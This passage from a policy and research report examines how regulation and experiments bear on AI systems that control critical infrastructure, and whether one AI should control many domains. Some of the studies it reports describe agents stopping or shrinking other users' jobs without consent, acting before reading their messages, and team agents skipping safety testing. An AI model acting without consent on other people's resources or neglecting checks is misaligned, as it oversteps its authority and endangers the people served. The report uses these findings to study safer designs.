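The high-risk rules largely do not apply to systems already on the market before the deadline unless their design changes significantly. For example, a supplier that lawfully sells one unit of an orchestrator in November 2027 can keep selling the same type and model after the deadline without meeting the rules. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change, but a long series of small updates would be harder to judge. Systems for public authorities, which could include a town's own waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

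#### Rules for the underlying model

The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties are already in force. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can add others, partly on the basis of their reach, which the Act presumes to be high when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A recital lists the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure as one factor in systemic risk.

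This part of the Act deals most directly with one model used by many operators. But the number of business users is a poor measure of what a model controls. The 400 companies in the earlier example, with 20 GW of solar farms and batteries, would be only 4% of the 10,000 business users needed to reach the threshold. The training threshold would probably cover a leading model anyway, but not a smaller one that a supplier built specially for energy companies. The Act sets no maximum on the infrastructure a model may control, even if the model is above either threshold.

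### What NIS2 adds

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the company that provides the AI, while NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, puts its duties on the operator. NIS2 covers larger organisations in water, energy, transport and health. It applies to their computer systems whatever software they run, so it can affect an orchestrator well before December 2027.

The waterworks must manage risks to the systems it depends on, including risks from its suppliers. It must plan for continuity, control access and, where appropriate, use multi-factor authentication. After a significant incident, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. If the orchestrator ran on a supplier's cloud, the waterworks would have to examine that supplier's security and prepare to keep water flowing without it.

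Preparing for an outage is different from guarding against wrong commands. NIS2 doesn't specifically require an independent chlorine sensor, but a waterworks could reasonably decide that it needs one to manage its risks.

The EU's NIS2 directive mostly places duties on individual operators. If 30 waterworks hire the same AI service, each has to examine the supplier, but none has to work out what would happen if all 30 lost the service at once. NIS2 also allows EU bodies and member states to assess a critical supply chain jointly. They could use this power to study a widely used AI model, but the result would be a risk assessment, not a cap on how many systems the model may control.

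### NIST and US law

The US has no federal law comparable to the AI Act. Federal advice on managing AI risk comes mainly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary.

NIST is developing an AI profile for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposes that the profile cover operational technology (OT) as well as IT and help operators tell suppliers what they need from an AI system. The profile would address predictable behaviour, graceful degradation (losing functions gradually instead of all at once) and fail-safe operation. Examples in the note include robots with conventional fail-safe controllers, and optimisation systems that alert human supervisors as their performance declines.

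These examples suggest that the profile will cover AI that operates equipment and will recommend some form of independent protection. The note, which NIST published in April 2026, doesn't mention a limit on how many systems one AI may control. No draft of the profile seems to be public yet.

In September, NIST released a draft revision of its main guide to operational technology (OT) security. The announcement, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), lists building automation and ships among the additions, so the guide will cover more of the places where companies might use an orchestrator. AI isn't on the list of changes. The comment period closed on 30 November.

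Voluntary guidance can gain legal force when a law refers to it. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone who deploys certain AI systems to control critical infrastructure to have a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognised frameworks such as NIST's. If NIST's new profile recommended limits on how many systems one AI may control, laws like this would give operators a reason to consider them.

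The table sets out how each document answers the four questions:

| Document | Binding? | Covers AI that actuates? | Independent protection | Limit on span of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OT guidance, December 2025 | No | Yes | Recommends failsafes and fallback | None |
| Agent guidance, May 2026 | No | Yes, but mainly for IT | Recommends limits that agents can't override | Advises against broad access; no number |
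| IEC 62443 | Through law or contract | Yes, like other software | Requires separate treatment of safety equipment | None |
| EU AI Act | Yes; high-risk rules from December 2027 | Yes, if high-risk | Mentions backups as one option | None |
| NIS2 | Yes | Yes, like other software | Not specifically required | None |
| NIST infrastructure profile | No | Planned | Plans to address fail-safe operation | None in the concept note |

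### Proposals to limit AI authority

No regulator, standards body or industry group seems to have publicly proposed a maximum number of domains one AI may control. The May 2026 guidance instead limits which tasks an agent should do, so it would keep an agent away from chlorine dosing even if that were its only job. DNV's proposed cap for solar inverters limits capacity per control system, whether or not AI is involved. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment" but leave each organisation to set the boundaries.

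Financial regulation has gone further on dependence on a single supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to consider this risk before they sign a technology contract for a critical function. EU supervisors also identify suppliers that matter to the whole financial system and oversee them directly. A similar law for infrastructure could put an AI service under supervision because 30 waterworks depend on it, even if each one were small. Like the financial law, it would not cap how many customers a critical supplier may have.

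Nobody has proposed a cap on how many critical domains one AI may control, so operators and vendors haven't had to argue against one. Their recent demands are about security. In *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026), the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, asks Congress and the administration to make operational resilience a central aim of AI security policy. The paper draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity.

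The coalition also wants more use of AI to defend OT networks, which could conflict with a cap. Suppose a security agent at the waterworks can disconnect any computer that appears to be under attack. It needs access to the pumps, the dosing and the generator, which a strict limit of two domains per AI would forbid. Yet a false alarm could make it disconnect all three, so exempting security tools would free some of the AI systems with the widest access from the cap. A better rule might let the agent monitor everything but require human approval to disconnect more than one domain at a time.

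To enforce any cap, regulators would need to know what each AI can command. Lee (2026) warns in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to their equipment. Lee runs Dragos, which sells that kind of monitoring, but the concern is reasonable. The December 2025 guidance already asks operators to keep an inventory of their AI components. Regulators would also need a list of the commands each AI can send, and would have to combine the lists from all operators that use the same supplier.

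## Experiments on separate and shared AI models

If a regulator capped the number of domains one AI may control, a hospital with a single orchestrator would have to replace it with several controllers. This would make the hospital safer only if the new controllers tended to fail at different times and could still coordinate. Researchers have tested both conditions, though mostly on software and text tasks.

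### Programs that fail together

The best-known test of independence predates language models and concerns N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any two versions fail together on one input in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After every program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

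The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and eight programs failed together on two inputs.

Students at different universities made some of the same mistakes. For example, more than one student checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and didn't blame the specification for the shared mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to reduce such faults.

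*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. The researchers combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, 48 of which passed the first 200 tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
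| Inputs on which at least two failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

The lower ratio for the AI agents is weak evidence that they fail more independently, because one very poor program accounts for most of the expected joint failures. Among the programs written in Pascal, joint failures were 155 times as common as expected.

Many agents made the same geometric mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that encloses them. Using different coding tools helped only a little. Two faulty programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) when they came from the same tool and in 87 of 158 pairs (55%) when they came from different tools.

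Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three, partly because the other two programs can outvote an occasional very bad one. Giving each hospital domain its own controller doesn't provide this benefit, because the lift controller can't outvote a bad command to the chillers. Voting would require three controllers in every domain, or 12 for the four domains in the original example.

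### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. A shared mistake can do harm whatever its cause, but a match doesn't prove that two models share a hidden flaw, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

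More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes without making more independent ones.

Several newer studies measure the correlation between errors, which is 0 if one model's errors are unrelated to another's and 1 if they match perfectly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.91 between estimates from the same model and 0.59 between estimates from different models. At 0.59, averaging estimates from 30 different models removes only about as much error as averaging 1.65 independent estimates.

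Buying models from different companies seems to reduce shared errors only modestly. Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other, after accounting for accuracy and other features. A shared base architecture added about 8 points where they could measure it. In Chen's tests, models from the same family had a correlation of 0.53 on a mixed set of questions, against 0.46 for models from different families, and 0.40 against 0.38 on a harder set. The study of small models found no clear family effect. A rule that four controllers must come from four companies would be easy to check, but on this evidence it wouldn't achieve much by itself.

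Some pairs of models make different mistakes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while most of the other models it tested had correlations of about 0.90 with each other. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The two studies measured errors differently and may have used different versions of the models, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but a low correlation on one task doesn't guarantee a low correlation on another.

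The answer format also affects how often models all fail together. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions in two formats. With multiple-choice answers, there was no question that every model got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers, they were all wrong on the same ten questions (13%). Choosing a water temperature or a fan speed is usually more like writing an answer than picking from a short list, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often every controller would be wrong at once.

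### Four models in the hospital

These correlations can replace the assumed values of β in the example of the hospital's four domains. The calculation needs several assumptions:

- Each controller fails with probability 0.01, and when there is only one orchestrator, its failure disables all four domains.
- The correlation that Chen measured on exam questions also applies to failures in the hospital.
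- Failures are correlated because some situations defeat every controller. In all other situations, the controllers fail independently.
- Harm grows with the square of the number of domains lost, as in the original example.

For rare failures, this is almost the same as the beta-factor model, with the correlation in place of β.

| Arrangement | Correlation | All four fail | At least one fails | Expected harm |
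|---|---|---|---|---|
| One orchestrator | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.16 |
| Four copies of one model | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.14 |
| Four different models | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.027 | 0.09 |
| Fully independent controllers | 0 | 0.00000001 | 0.039 | 0.04 |

Four copies of the same model barely improve on one orchestrator here, although they do limit the damage from a crash or a stolen login. Four different models more than halve the chance of losing every system, which is useful but far short of the millionfold reduction that full independence would give.

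The advantage also depends on finding four equally good models. Suppose the best model fails 1% of the time and the other three fail 2% of the time, with the same correlation of 0.42. Expected harm rises to about 0.16, the same as if the best model controlled everything. A cap that forces a hospital to use worse models could therefore have no benefit.

The figures for losing all four domains are less reliable than those for expected harm. Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often three or more models all fail together. On one set of mathematics problems, a standard calculation from pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of problems, but they did so on 5.2%. The gap shrinks as the group gets smaller and disappears for two models. Expected harm doesn't have this problem when harm grows with the square of the losses,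 because it then depends only on how often each model fails and how often each pair fails together.

The weakest assumption is that exam results apply to equipment controllers. In the experiments, every model answered the same question, whereas a cooling controller and a lift controller have different jobs. A situation that one controller handles badly may be easy for the other, so the real correlation between their failures could be much lower. But if both controllers use the same faulty weather feed, they may fail together even if their models have nothing in common. The models in Chen's comparison were also wrong on roughly 14% to 26% of questions, and the correlation might be quite different for controllers that fail only 1% of the time.

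### Separate agents with a shared resource

Separate controllers have to share resources, such as the limited power from a hospital's generators. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well AI agents do this in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings. It compared one agent that served all the users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The experiments used up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

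The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings were:

| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share an overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers share test machines before a deadline | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
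| Urgent patients need places in a full clinic, and their details arrive over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. A single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did.

The teams failed for different reasons. In the computing budget experiment, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to 16. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. In the clinic experiment, missing information was usually not the main problem for Opus 5. When details were scattered, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of the cases where Opus 5 failed to book a patient in time.

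The personal assistants often acted before reading their messages. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of completed runs, but had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. A hospital could have the same problem if its bed controller moved patients before processing a message about reduced ventilation.

Most of these problems had a fix, but no single fix worked everywhere. With a simple software check that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 succeeded in 73% of the runs it had previously failed, compared with 46% when those runs were repeated without changes. Letting only a lead agent place the order did little better than repeating the runs. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%. The single agent's rate was 84%, but it seems to have worked without those instructions.

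With the computing budget, adding a lead agent improved the teams at every size, even when the lead could only give advice. This is encouraging for a hospital that wants coordination without giving one AI control of everything. But if every controller follows the lead's advice, a mistake in it can still affect every domain, so each domain would need its own limits.

Letting agents message each other didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message each other succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 70% for those that could. The agents without messaging did better because they had shared patient notes and a calendar. Shared records of planned actions may therefore be a better way to coordinate a building's equipment than free-form chat.

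Each agent in the experiment worked for a different user with different goals, but a hospital can give all its controllers the same goals. The gap between one controller and several might therefore be smaller in a hospital.

### Teams that check less

A common goal doesn't guarantee that somebody checks the whole system. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. The study covered five Claude models, typically with about 30 runs for each arrangement.

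In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

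With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its results on another task.

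Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation fits the recommender less well, because the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

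The hospital ward's conflict between patient transfers and ventilation could arise in the same way. If each controller manages only its own domain, there may be no one tracking their combined effects.

Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Even then, Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points below the single agent for the recommender.

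The remedy is hard to reconcile with a cap on domains, because a safety lead that can change everything has about as much control as an orchestrator. Srinivasan and colleagues also tried a weaker arrangement, in which programmers reported safety concerns to a manager who could read the files but not edit them. This didn't close the gap on the sepsis task. Advisory leads did help in *Worse Together*, so the evidence on coordinators with limited authority is mixed. A hospital might do better to have a lead agent look for dangerous combinations and ordinary software block those the hospital can define in advance.

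### Divided control in simulated buildings and grids

*One Agent per Zone* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) studied divided control of physical equipment in a simulated three-storey office. Each of 15 zones had its own small AI controller, which was not a language model. The controllers did not message each other, but each could read how much power the other two floors were using and tended to use less power when that figure was high.

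The building's peak demand averaged 88.3 kW over five simulated years of weather, 3% to 17% below the peaks under the other methods tested. The improvement depended on live meter readings, and the controllers stopped coordinating when the researchers substituted the previous day's readings. The controllers also had to respond differently from one another, because otherwise all five on a floor could reduce their demand at once and then raise it together.

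Compared with a simple reactive rule that kept people about as comfortable, the AI controllers lowered the monthly peaks by 4% in total but used about 10% more energy. Kasnesis and colleagues didn't test a central controller for the whole building, so their result shows that separate controllers can coordinate, but not how much better or worse a central one would be. All 15 controllers also depended on the meters, so a bad reading could mislead many of them at once.

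Language-model agents can have a similar problem when they all receive the same input. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could send jobs to two services with limited capacity. Groups of GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini agents divided the jobs better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. Copies of a model that control separate chillers might likewise need different start times so that the chillers don't all switch on at once.

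Power grids have many more possible actions than an office. *MARLEM* (2026), a simulation framework for local energy markets, describes a trade-off between central and decentralised control. A central controller with perfect information can in theory find the best plan, while a decentralised system handles growth better and keeps more data private. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) takes an intermediate approach, dividing decisions about how to connect a simulated grid among several learning agents under a coordinator. This makes each agent's task smaller, but a faulty coordinator could still affect the whole grid.

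Simulations can leave out much of what goes wrong in real plants, such as stuck valves, mislabelled sensors and staff who override a setting and forget to restore it. They can also overstate the effects of errors, because real equipment often has local limits that reject dangerous commands. The exact percentages in these studies therefore probably won't carry over to a hospital or a grid, though the causes of failure, such as unread messages and shared bad data, are more likely to.

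### Measuring independence before installation

An operator can test candidate models on its own equipment data without letting them control anything. Suppose a hospital gives two models the same 1,000 difficult situations, taken from past records and simulated faults, and each model proposes a harmful command in 50 of them. If the errors were independent, the models would fail together in about two or three cases. Twenty joint failures would mean a correlation of about 0.37, and the hospital could examine those cases to find out what the models had in common. It would learn much more from this test than from knowing that the models came from different companies.

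Confirming the result in live operation takes longer. If two controllers each fail on 1% of days, independent failures would coincide about once in 27 years. With a correlation of 0.42, they would coincide about every eight months. Two years without a joint failure would be good evidence against a correlation that high, but it couldn't distinguish a correlation of 0.05 from zero.

Testing is impractical for much rarer failures. Butler and Finelli argue in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at the extremely low rates life-critical systems require. A hospital could show that two models are less alike than two copies of one model, but it couldn't show through testing that they will almost never fail together.
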